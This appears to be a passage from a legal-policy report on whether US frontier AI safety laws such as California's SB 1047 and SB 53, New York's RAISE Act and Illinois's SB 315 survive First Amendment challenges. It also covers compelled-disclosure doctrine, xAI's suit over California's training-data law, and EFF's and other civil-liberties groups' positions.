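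The *Bernstein* panel also distinguished rules aimed at expression from laws of general application. A building permit law, for example, gives a city few chances to censor anyone, even though the city might misuse it against a newspaper that wants a new printing plant. SB 1047 looks more like the permit law because it would have covered a large enough protein-design model as well as a chatbot. But the best-known models near its threshold were language models, and a court might have given that more weight.

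Federal actions in 2026 resemble the *Bernstein* licensing system more closely. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers to comply. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the decision followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) reported that the government approved early customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 one at a time. Officials in both cases had wide discretion and few visible criteria. But they restricted access to a hosted service, so a challenger would have to rely more on users' rights than on the claim that code is speech.

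People with different views of AI regulation noticed the change. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, thezvi called White House vetting a "prior restraint" but argued that a well-designed version was probably necessary. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warned that the government's power to sanction AI companies had few clear limits and put protected expression at risk. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thought it unclear whether weights are speech but wanted First Amendment protections in any system that licenses them. The time limits and court review that *Freedman* required are obvious candidates for those protections.

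### Intermediate or strict scrutiny

If a court decides that releasing weights is at least partly expressive, the level of scrutiny matters a great deal. In Lawfare, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argued for intermediate scrutiny because SB 1047 regulated weights for what they could do, regardless of what they might express. They thought the bill would survive that test. The Supreme Court has counted even preventing petty crime as a substantial interest, they reasoned, so preventing mass casualties must qualify, and the state would not have to choose the least restrictive method.

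They compared the bill to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which also stops protesters from burning effigies. Such a ban is constitutional because a fire can spread whatever message it is meant to send. The three applied the same reasoning to a model that its developer has no safe way to release. If testers could get the model to design a new biological weapon and the developer could not prevent this, the developer might have to shelve the model, which the three did not consider a First Amendment violation.

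Paradis would apply strict scrutiny, because he regards language models as pure speech and a rule about their size or distribution as a direct burden on that speech. Even if he is wrong about weights, the fire comparison is weak for a model that explains how to grow a pathogen, because such a model, unlike a fire, does its damage by telling someone something. A tester has to judge the content of the model's answers to know whether it is dangerous, so a rule that depends on those answers looks at least partly content-based. The comparison is better for a model that carries out a cyberattack itself, since the danger there lies in an act.

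A safety law could survive strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied demanding review to a ban on giving terrorist organisations training and expert advice, and upheld it. Paradis acknowledged that laws restricting speech on national-security grounds sometimes survive, and he thought existing doctrine would support laws against AI systems that generate instructions for making illegal drugs. The *Lawfare* article argued that most of the capabilities covered by SB 1047 would fall into categories of speech that government may already restrict, such as speech integral to a crime. The two sides are fairly close on a narrow rule against dangerous instructions, but they disagree much more about rules that single out models by size. The Assembly committee's own doubts about compute thresholds would make the one in SB 1047 hard to defend as narrowly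 tailored.

A state would need evidence under either standard. If a court followed *Junger*, forecasts of catastrophe would probably not be enough without test results or expert testimony about what the models can do.

### One duty, two kinds of release

Suppose a law requires developers to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to withhold it until safeguards reduce the risk to a reasonable level. Two companies train equally capable models, and testers get useful weapons advice from both.

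One company sells access through its own servers. It filters questions and answers, checks the identity of customers who ask for advanced biology, and closes suspicious accounts. The model passes a second test and goes on sale. The law has delayed the launch and removed a narrow range of answers. Because the company never planned to publish its weights, the claim that code is speech hardly helps it. It would have to argue that the law overrides its editorial choices or denies users answers they have a right to receive. The state could reply that users may still ask about almost anything else.

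The other company wants to publish its weights. Its filters and identity checks run on its own servers, so they will not protect copies on other people's machines, and strangers may be able to remove any trained refusals by fine-tuning the model. The company can meet the law's safety standard only if it can keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model, perhaps by filtering the training data. Otherwise, the law that requires better safeguards from the hosting company bans this one from publishing. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein acknowledged that SB 1047 would restrict some open releases in this way, though only where the developer could not certify that the model was reasonably safe.

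The open-weights company therefore has the stronger speech claim. Rozenshtein would answer that most people use models through the cloud and do not need the weights. That answer covers ordinary users, but not a scientist who wants to examine the weights, which hosted services do not normally allow. A researcher who publishes weights so that colleagues can study how a model works is probably the closest modern counterpart to Bernstein. The Ninth Circuit panel refused to accept that the licensing scheme was excused because he could have expressed his ideas in other ways. Under intermediate scrutiny, however, such alternatives can count in the state's favour, so a legislature could improve its chances by letting the company share the weights with vetted laboratories.

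## The claim that safety disclosures are compelled speech

The enacted laws rely on disclosure instead of SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases, so the prior-restraint argument barely applies to them. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of researchers and policy experts, and Wiener revised SB 53 to follow their June 2025 report more closely (Tran, 2025, *Governing Frontier AI*). Opponents who wanted to raise the First Amendment then had to object to the disclosure requirements themselves.

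The compelled-speech objection avoids the hardest question in the earlier one, whether model weights are expression, because a safety framework is an ordinary written document. But the law allows states to require many factual disclosures, and a developer that won would gain less. It could avoid disclosing its safety work, whereas a successful challenge to SB 1047's release rule would have let it release a model that the state wanted it to withhold.

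### NetChoice's letter on the RAISE Act

NetChoice asked Governor Hochul to veto the RAISE Act on 17 June 2025, soon after New York's legislature passed it. In the letter, *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025), the trade association's director of policy, Patrick Hedger, made five numbered objections. He objected first to the patchwork of state laws. He then argued that the bill blamed developers for what malicious users do, that its standards were too vague to follow, that the uncertainty would stifle innovation, and, last, that the bill would compel speech.

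Hedger made the point in four sentences and identified only one duty, the requirement that a company describe how it will "reduce the risk of critical harm". He did not mention incident reports or call any part of the bill a prior restraint. He relied on *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 decision in which the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law on children's safety online.

The speech paragraph is one of five numbered points of about equal length. But Hedger left it out of his closing summary, where he asked for a veto because of ill-defined standards, misplaced liability and harm to the state's economy. When he warned of a "chilling effect", a phrase from free-speech law, he meant an effect on research and development. Even if Hochul had accepted the speech paragraph in full, it would have given her a reason to rewrite one duty, but hardly a reason to reject the whole bill. NetChoice's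 press release, *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act*, listed the five points in the same order.

All this makes compelled speech look like a supplementary argument. But NetChoice was the plaintiff in the case that Hedger cited and had won that ruling ten months earlier, so it had not necessarily borrowed the argument from civil-liberties groups for the occasion. The ruling does not bind courts in New York, which is in a different federal circuit.

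### The general rule and the Zauderer exception

The general rule favours the objectors. A law that tells someone what to say dictates the content of speech, so courts start from strict scrutiny. The main exception is for commercial speech. At its core this means speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement, and judges disagree about how much further the category extends. A law that compels commercial speech may face one of two easier tests, which take their names from Supreme Court cases. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, distinguished the three standards:

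| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone says | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law |
| *Central Hudson*, a form of intermediate scrutiny | For commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, with no more regulation than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | For commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest, and no undue burden |

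The lenient test dates from 1985. Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Ohio, had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without adding that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require the extra information, reasoning that an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding accurate facts about his own services. Courts later extended the test beyond misleading advertisements, for example to cigarette warnings and country-of-origin labels on meat. Most disclosure laws judged under this test survive. Some judges and companies want to apply it only to disclosures that prevent deception, a view Sokhansanj and Arnold described as a minority position.

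In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court gave new weight to *Zauderer*'s requirement that a compelled disclosure be "uncontroversial". California had ordered licensed crisis pregnancy centres, which oppose abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice concerned the state's services instead of the centres' own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The majority added that it was not questioning long-established health and safety warnings.

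Lower courts disagree on how controversial a required disclosure can be. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's warning about carrying a mobile phone in a pocket, because the warning did not make shops take sides in a heated political dispute. But later decisions rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. By that reasoning, a state that ordered developers to announce that their models might cause mass deaths would risk losing in court, since AI researchers disagree about that too. Under the three frontier laws, each developer writes its own text instead of repeating a scripted warning, and it may conclude that the risk is low.

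### X Corp. and the line between facts and judgments

*X Corp. v. Bonta*, from September 2024, is the most important precedent for a law that sets the topics of a disclosure and leaves the wording to the company. California's AB 587 required large social media companies to post their terms of service and report to the Attorney General twice a year on how they moderated content. The reports had to cover categories the state chose, including hate speech and misinformation. The trial court applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand.

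The Ninth Circuit disagreed about the category reports, holding that they were not commercial speech. It applied strict scrutiny and found them probably unconstitutional. A company could not fill in the state's categories without taking a position on what the judges called "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". But the panel also suggested that a state could make companies disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies. FIRE, which had filed a brief against the law, later used the ruling to argue against state AI bills in *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*.

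*NetChoice v. Bonta*, the case in Hedger's letter, was decided a few weeks before *X Corp.* and followed similar reasoning. The children's law in that case required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children and their plans to reduce them. The court applied strict scrutiny because companies had to "opine on" children's exposure to harmful content. Hedger saw the same problem in the RAISE Act, which also makes a company discuss harm. The comparison is only partly convincing. A website that reports on harmful content has to judge what other people say, while a developer that reports on critical harm mainly discusses weapons, cyberattacks and deaths. Still, some of that harm would come from a model's answers, so the developer would sometimes have to judge words too.

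In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit gave its clearest account yet of which corporate reports a state may demand, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a case about two California climate laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It treated those figures as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. It did not let the state require reports on emissions by suppliers, customers and other third parties, which it thought too remote from the company's own business, or reports on climate-related financial risk.

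The risk-reporting requirement failed because it called for predictions about future legislation, lawsuits and reputational damage, and for opinions about how climate change should shape a company's strategy. The judges regarded these as subjective views on a politically contested subject, expressed within a framework the state prescribed. They were ruling on preliminary injunctions, so both sides can still present more evidence. The panel also split 2 to 1. Judge Bennett would have blocked the emissions law entirely, because he thought a company's figures do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*.

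### Frameworks, incident reports and risk assessments

Suppose a developer makes three disclosures as it prepares to launch a model. It publishes a framework that explains how it tests for knowledge of biological weapons and who can halt a launch. It tells a state agency that an intruder copied the weights of an earlier model. It also publishes a summary of its forecast that a malicious customer probably could not use the new model to make a dangerous pathogen. Sokhansanj and Arnold advised legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments and to connect disclosures to a product. The forecast is the hardest of the three to defend on both counts.

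**Incident reports** are the disclosures safest from a compelled-speech challenge. They resemble a company's report of its own emissions, because they record a past event that the company is best placed to know about. A developer could object that an emergency agency is not a customer, so the report is unrelated to any commercial transaction. Sending the report to an official instead of the public does not alone remove the objection. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the First Amendment still applied to a children's law that had companies give their risk reports to the Attorney General on request.

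A requirement to report incidents might survive even strict scrutiny. The state has an obvious interest in responding to a dangerous event, and it may have no other way to learn about one that only the developer can see. Illinois, for example, shortens its reporting deadline from 72 hours to 24 if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Developers still have to judge whether a near miss counts as an incident, so they could dispute a particular fine, but they would have much less room to challenge the duty to report.

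**Safety frameworks** are harder to classify. The remark in *X Corp.* about existing policies helps the state, since a framework describes what a company does. Some developers published such material before any law required it, and Tran gives Anthropic as an example. A business customer might use these documents to compare suppliers, which would help the state argue that the frameworks are commercial speech.

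However, the statutes also specify the topics a company must address. In Illinois, a framework must cover thresholds for catastrophic risk, measures to reduce that risk, security for model weights, outside evaluations and internal governance. A company that has never set a threshold must set one to describe it. California could reply that it is regulating a safety practice and that the document only records that practice, like a factory's emergency plan. That reply seems stronger for cybersecurity than for how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, a question on which a company might prefer to say nothing.

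Assessments of catastrophic risk are the most exposed to a compelled-speech challenge. Illinois requires large developers to summarize them in the report on each new model, and SB 53's reports must explain how a developer evaluates and reduces such risks. Like the climate-risk reports, these summaries concern uncertain future events, and the state defines the risk. They also depend partly on what strangers will do with the model, much as the reports the court objected to depended on other companies' emissions.

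The state could reply that much of an assessment consists of test results, which are facts about the developer's own product. It could also argue that a forecast of physical harm is less political than an opinion about how climate change should affect corporate strategy, and that preventing mass deaths is a stronger interest than informing investors. These arguments might be enough under intermediate scrutiny, but strict scrutiny would also require the state to show that nothing less restrictive would work.

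In *Sanchez* the court said California could encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly instead of requiring climate reports. Direct regulation of AI risk would mean rules about testing, safeguards or release, which SB 1047 attempted. A developer could then object to a disclosure law because the state could have regulated releases, and to a release law because the state could have required only disclosure. No court has to accept both objections, but legislators cannot avoid a First Amendment challenge just by choosing disclosure over direct regulation. A bill would be legally safer if it required developers to report their tests, methods and results but not their overall judgment of the danger, though the public would then lose the opinion of the people who know the model best.

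### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

The first court test of compelled disclosure by AI developers concerns training data, not catastrophic risk. Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary covers twelve topics, including the datasets' sources and approximate size and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. Excerpts in Reason (2026) show that developers must also say how they cleaned the data and when they collected it.

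xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued on 29 December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. The company made three constitutional claims: that the law compelled it to speak and discriminated against its viewpoint, that the forced disclosure took its property, and that the terms were too vague. A ruling on property or vagueness could end AB 2013 without doing much damage to other transparency laws. The speech claim reaches further. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thought the complaint worth following as a preview of later constitutional arguments, although the law itself was modest.

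On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal court for the Central District of California refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He started from strict scrutiny but decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they helped people compare AI models. xAI had argued that the law's real aim was to eliminate bias in training data, and quoted a legislative analysis as evidence. Bernal replied that the passage came from a supporter's testimony and that nothing in the statute required a company to discuss bias.

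Bernal was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he did not apply *Zauderer*, the lenient test California would have preferred. The Supreme Court had used that test only for misleading advertising, and he thought this case was even further from its origins. He applied *Central Hudson* instead and found it too early to tell whether the law required more than necessary. xAI had to show that it was likely to win, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of its "generalizations and hypotheticals". He left the law in effect but wrote that the company had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026).

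xAI appealed. Its brief called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The company wants strict scrutiny, while the state wants a test easier than Bernal's. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warned that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Even a ruling that confirmed intermediate scrutiny would give companies a firmer basis for suing, so the state could win this appeal and still find its later laws harder to defend.

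The briefs supporting California include one from a free-speech organization, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* argued that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that bring out accurate information about commercial products, and that AB 2013 did not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly. The publisher of the magazine Mother Jones also filed a brief for the state, and has a stake in the matter because it is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles. Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI's Lawsuit* pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were complying with AB 2013.

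The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026, nine days after the climate decision. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent rulings that had upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Questions at a hearing are an unreliable guide to the outcome. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

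### No reported suit against a frontier law

News reports and legal commentary up to early December 2026 mention no First Amendment suit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, though coverage can miss a recent filing. The closest case is another xAI suit, filed in April over a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) reports that one of xAI's claims was that the law compelled disclosures about how developers reduce bias. The law covered systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending, regardless of the computing power behind them. The Justice Department, which had a new task force for challenging state AI laws, joined the case on equal-protection grounds but did not take up the speech claim, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination'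 Law*.

Timing is part of the explanation, since only SB 53 was in force during 2026 and most of the Illinois duties do not start until 2028. But companies can sue before they are fined. xAI sued before AB 2013 took effect, and Judge Bernal accepted that it had standing because the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* describes.

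Few companies could sue over these laws, and some of them have endorsed the laws. Schweikert (2026) reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. On the day the bill passed the Illinois House, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit all three states' requirements, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Either company would find it awkward to tell a judge that requiring such documents violates its rights. A developer that sued would also draw attention to whatever it did not want to publish about safety. Training data disclosure is a more attractive subject for a lawsuit, because a company can say it is protecting trade secrets from competitors.

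NetChoice has fewer of these inhibitions, since it can sue on behalf of its members. In November 2026 it challenged a New York law that requires mental-health warnings on social media, as Mion (2026) reported in *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label law*. It complained that the state was making companies "speak the state's preferred message", according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. NetChoice had told Hochul that the RAISE Act raised the same kind of problem. Its decision to challenge the warning law instead suggests that the speech objection to the RAISE Act mattered less to it, but it could also be waiting for the Ninth Circuit's decision on AB 2013 or for the RAISE Act to take effect.

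The absence of a lawsuit is therefore very weak evidence about whether these laws would survive a speech claim, though it is decent evidence about potential challengers' priorities. No judge has upheld a frontier statute against such a claim, and the risk-assessment duty looks more vulnerable after *Sanchez* than it did when Newsom signed SB 53.

The issue could also reach a court through enforcement. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). If the state relies on SB 53's disclosure duties in that case, OpenAI could raise the First Amendment as a defence, even though it endorsed much the same duties in Illinois.

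## What the civil-liberties groups said about frontier bills

The speech objections to particular frontier bills came from trade associations. Chamber of Progress called SB 1047 a prior restraint, and NetChoice told Hochul that the RAISE Act would compel speech. Civil-liberties groups make such arguments in court far more often, but they said much less about these bills. Of four national groups with a long record on online speech (EFF, FIRE, the ACLU and CDT), only EFF appears in the official registers for SB 1047, as a conditional supporter. None of the four appears in the register for SB 53.

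### Positions on record

Before a California legislative committee hears a bill, it publishes an analysis that normally ends with a list of the organisations that have taken a position. For SB 1047, the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) prepared an analysis for its hearing on 2 April, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) prepared another for 18 June. The latest list for SB 53 is in the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which heard the bill on 11 September, two days before the end of the session.

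| Group | SB 1047, 2 April 2024 | SB 1047, 18 June 2024 | SB 53, 11 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFF | Not in the register, but wrote on 26 March: support if amended | Support if amended | No position found |
| FIRE | No position found | No position found | No position found |
| ACLU | No position found | No position found | No position found |
| CDT | No position found | No position found | No position found |
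| Oakland Privacy, a local anti-surveillance group | No position found | Support if amended | Support |

In June 2024 the Assembly committee listed 19 opponents of SB 1047 and two more that would oppose it unless Wiener amended it. All 21 were businesses or business associations, and several, such as the California Land Title Association and the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance, had little to do with AI. The Civil Justice Association of California is a business-backed organisation that campaigns to limit lawsuits, though its name sounds like that of a rights group.

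Two months later, a coalition wrote to Newsom asking him to veto SB 1047. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* lists NetChoice, the R Street Institute and TechFreedom among the signers, but not EFF, FIRE, the ACLU or CDT.

A group's absence from the lists of supporters and opponents in a bill analysis does not prove that it took no position. EFF wrote to the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee a week before the April hearing, but the committee's staff left it off both lists. They may have finished too early to include the letter, since they checked their web citations on the day EFF sent it. They also had no heading for conditional support. "CDT" appears dozens of times in these analyses, but it stands for the California Department of Technology, not the Center for Democracy and Technology. The Center for Digital Democracy, which supported SB 53, is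 a separate organisation.

The civil-liberties groups' silence on the RAISE Act is harder to confirm, because New York's legislature does not routinely publish registers like California's. FIRE does not appear to have taken a position on that bill either.

### EFF's letter of 26 March 2024

EFF (2024) told the committee's chair, Tom Umberg, that its position on SB 1047 was "support if amended". EFF said it could not support the bill as written and asked Wiener to refocus it on CalCompute, a proposed public cloud computing cluster. CalCompute was a secondary part of the bill, so this change would have removed or sidelined most of the safety regulation. A trade association might have called the same position "oppose unless amended". Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill, also praised CalCompute.

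But EFF wrote that asking developers to assess the risks of their systems "is good practice and should be standard". It mostly objected to how the March draft turned that practice into law.

Some objections were about drafting. Developers would have had to report any "artificial intelligence safety incident", which included a model's "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" without a user's request. EFF pointed out that the bill defined neither "sustained sequence" nor "unsafe behavior". The list of hazardous capabilities also ended with a catch-all for other threats of comparable severity, and EFF asked who would decide which threats qualified, and by what measure. These were fair questions, since developers would have needed to know what counted as an incident to report it within 72 hours.

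EFF's complaint about criminal penalties was less accurate. The March draft included a "positive safety determination", in which a developer certified under penalty of perjury that a model had no hazardous capabilities. EFF described this as a criminal penalty for failing to predict the future correctly. But perjury means stating something one knows to be false, so an honest mistake would not have been a crime. The draft also treated a developer that made a good-faith error as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. EFF's reply that problems might take longer than that to appear was stronger. A developer that discovered a problem in the third month would have lost this protection, although the consequences would have been civil.

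EFF quoted an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor to show why a developer cannot simply build a safe model. Criminals can use a language model to write phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. But "phishing emails are just regular emails", and the harmful part is the web page or attachment, which the model has no access to. The model could avoid helping with phishing only by refusing to write any emails, including legitimate marketing.

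The example shows that a model often cannot detect what its answer will be used for, but it does not easily apply to the harms in SB 1047. Detailed instructions for spreading a pathogen are dangerous whatever the user says about them. The comparison works better for cyberattacks, where the same code may help someone defend a network or break into it.

EFF also raised a privacy objection that was absent from the main industry letters. SB 1047 required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, keep records for seven years and give them to the state on request. By June the required details included payment sources, phone numbers and IP addresses. Few people would have bought that much computing power, so the immediate intrusion was small. But the March draft had no $100 million cost condition, and it also covered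 smaller models that performed about as well as those above the compute threshold. As computing became cheaper, the rule could have applied to more customers.

The same operators had to be able to shut a model down. EFF said the bill left unclear how the Attorney General, the proposed Frontier Model Division and law-enforcement agencies could demand customer records or a shutdown. It warned of "troublesome government control over models" that people might be using lawfully. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Attorney General would have to sue, and a court could order a shutdown only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. That answers part of the objection but leaves open what an operator should do if an agency makes an informal request.

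This passage is the closest EFF came to a speech objection, but the letter doesn't mention speech, expression or the Constitution. EFF could easily have argued that a state power to switch off a lawful language model threatens expression, and it had represented Daniel Bernstein in the leading case on code as speech. It may have left the argument out because a letter asking a legislator for changes is a poor place to call his bill unconstitutional. It may also have doubted that the argument would work against this bill.

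### Competition and the overlap with industry

EFF feared that only the richest corporations would be able to comply with a confusing law. It wanted the CalCompute cluster to let smaller developers compete with those corporations, and it insisted that California fund the cluster in full so that the project would not depend on them. It also asked Wiener to "guard against industry capture".

Almost everyone involved claimed to be protecting competition. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models, and that SB 1047's rules on fair pricing would help start-ups. Chamber of Progress argued that the bill favoured the largest existing models and would leave fewer new ones to challenge them. It had raised competition on 11 March, two weeks before EFF's letter, so it did not take the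 point from there. There is also no reason to think EFF took the point from Chamber of Progress, since EFF had warned in 2017 that SESTA would protect large platforms from smaller rivals.

EFF's advice on funding was closest to that of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, which supported the bill. The institute warned the committee that private donations to CalCompute could give large technology companies influence over it.

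The civil-liberties groups' objections overlapped most with those of business opponents on liability. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, complained of vague requirements, possible criminal liability and penalties for "failing to foresee and block any harmful use of their models by others". EFF had made all three points in March. The coalition also objected that the bill was inconsistent with federal rules and would raise compliance costs, while EFF also raised concerns about privacy and state access to records. The shared objections follow fairly directly from the bill's text, and any careful lawyer might have raised them. Each side's additional points match its usual concerns, as one would expect if they had reached their conclusions separately.

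The two sides differed more clearly over SB 53. In 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce had worried about SB 1047's effect on start-ups. In 2025 it joined TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association in objecting to SB 53's focus on large developers, arguing that small ones, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, could also build dangerous models. The three associations said they had held this view during the SB 1047 debate, and the governor's expert group had made the same point. But covering more small companies would have worsened the problem EFF had raised.

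The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed a long extract from the associations' letter. Besides developer size, the associations objected to the treatment of companies that modify a model, the risk to trade secrets, the whistleblower rules and the penalties. They made no First Amendment argument in that extract, though NetChoice had made one in its letter to Hochul three months earlier.

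### How the bills changed after the letter

Wiener and the committees dealt with several of EFF's complaints, though often for other reasons. One of the committees proposed its own amendments to SB 1047 in June, and SB 53 left out much more.

| EFF's complaint in March 2024 | SB 1047 with the committee's June amendments | SB 53 in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "Sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" undefined | Phrase removed; an incident must increase the risk of a critical harm | Four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm |
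| Catch-all for other comparable harms | Kept | Replaced by a closed list |
| Criminal liability for a wrong prediction | Safety determination removed; compliance certificates still under penalty of perjury | Civil penalties only; reasonable good-faith statements exempt |
| Customer records open to the state | Kept | Not included |
| Unclear shutdown powers | Developers not responsible for shutting down copies they do not control; cluster operators still need the ability | Not included |
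| CalCompute should be the focus | Kept as one part of a larger bill | Kept as one part of a smaller bill |

EFF was still listed as "support if amended" in June, but the committee may have carried EFF's position forward from March. Staff who prepared the SB 53 register warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after late changes. At the next hearing on SB 1047, on 2 July, each side had two main witnesses, with about two minutes each. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), the committee's chair asked everyone else to state only a name, an organisation and a position, so there is very little in those statements about a group's reasons.

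The version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed still included one of the requirements EFF had objected to, that cluster operators check whether customers intended to train a covered model. Penalties started at $50,000 for a first violation. EFF therefore had a privacy reason to oppose the final bill, but it was not among the named signers of the veto letter.

SB 53 dropped the customer checks and the shutdown duty but kept the public cluster. Oakland Privacy, which had shared EFF's conditional position in June 2024, supported the new bill outright. EFF did not register a position, perhaps because it was satisfied or had more urgent work. In its review of the 2024 session, EFF said it had monitored nearly 100 California bills, on subjects from police surveillance to AI and copyright.

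### FIRE's AI record, and the silence of the ACLU and CDT

FIRE was active on AI throughout this period but concentrated on other kinds of bills. Its president, Greg Lukianoff, testified to a House subcommittee in February 2024, around the time Wiener introduced SB 1047. He warned that overregulation could limit AI's value as a tool for producing knowledge. Another FIRE representative, John Coleman, testified to Kentucky legislators in January 2026. FIRE evidently had staff who could lobby on AI, so a lack of capacity does not fully explain its absence from the frontier debates.

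The bills FIRE campaigned on mostly regulated what AI systems produce or who may use them. Bans on political deepfakes restrict speech based on its content, and labelling rules compel speech. The GUARD Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, would make chatbot companies verify users' ages and bar minors from AI companions, which raises the question of whether adults must identify themselves before reading or speaking. FIRE also issued a statement on TRAIGA, a general Texas AI law that has no compute threshold.

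These subjects are much closer to FIRE's usual cases than a duty to test a model for biological weapons knowledge. That is probably the simplest explanation for its choice of targets, but it fits the disclosure laws less well. FIRE used *X Corp. v. Bonta* against other state AI bills and could have made a similar argument against SB 53's risk reports, but it is not known to have done so.

FIRE's choices do not fit well with the idea that it was working for the AI industry. Much of the industry wanted to defeat SB 1047 more than any other state bill, and FIRE could have supplied a constitutional argument against it with more credibility than a trade association. However, FIRE did help AI companies with its brief for Character Technologies and its opposition to chatbot rules, which would have satisfied a donor who cared mainly about chatbots.

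CDT gave a First Amendment warning about export controls on model weights in spring 2024, but it does not seem to have used that argument against SB 1047. ACLU affiliates regularly lobby in Sacramento, so the ACLU too could easily have registered a position. We cannot infer from either group's absence whether it considered the bills lawful.

### EFF's positions on other AI bills

EFF's record on other bills suggests that it did not oppose AI regulation in principle. In a mid-2024 review of California legislation, EFF praised a bill that would stop the state from buying AI services unless the provider met set standards, calling it a "critical first step". The description matches SB 892, whose standards would have covered safety, privacy and discrimination. Companies selling AI to the state would have had reason to prefer weaker requirements. In the same review, EFF opposed a bill on digital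 licence plates because it would let the plates track where people drove. Its objection to SB 1047's customer records reflects the same concern about surveillance.

In its letter on SB 1047, EFF had complained that catastrophic risk drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. AB 2930 addressed one of those harms by making companies assess whether automated tools discriminated against people in decisions such as hiring. Byte Back's *California Privacy and AI Legislation Update* (2024) reports that EFF nevertheless opposed the bill in August 2024, as did the American Staffing Association. Their reasons may have been opposite, since a civil-liberties group can find a discrimination bill too weak while an employers' group finds it too strict. Without knowing those reasons, we cannot tell from the shared opposition whether EFF had moved towards the industry's view.

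AB 412, a later California copyright bill, would require developers of generative AI to keep records of copyrighted works in their training data and respond to copyright owners' questions about them. EFF opposed the bill and continued to do so in 2026, arguing that small developers could not afford the work and that large companies would gain an advantage. EFF had made essentially the same competition argument against SB 1047, which had a different purpose.

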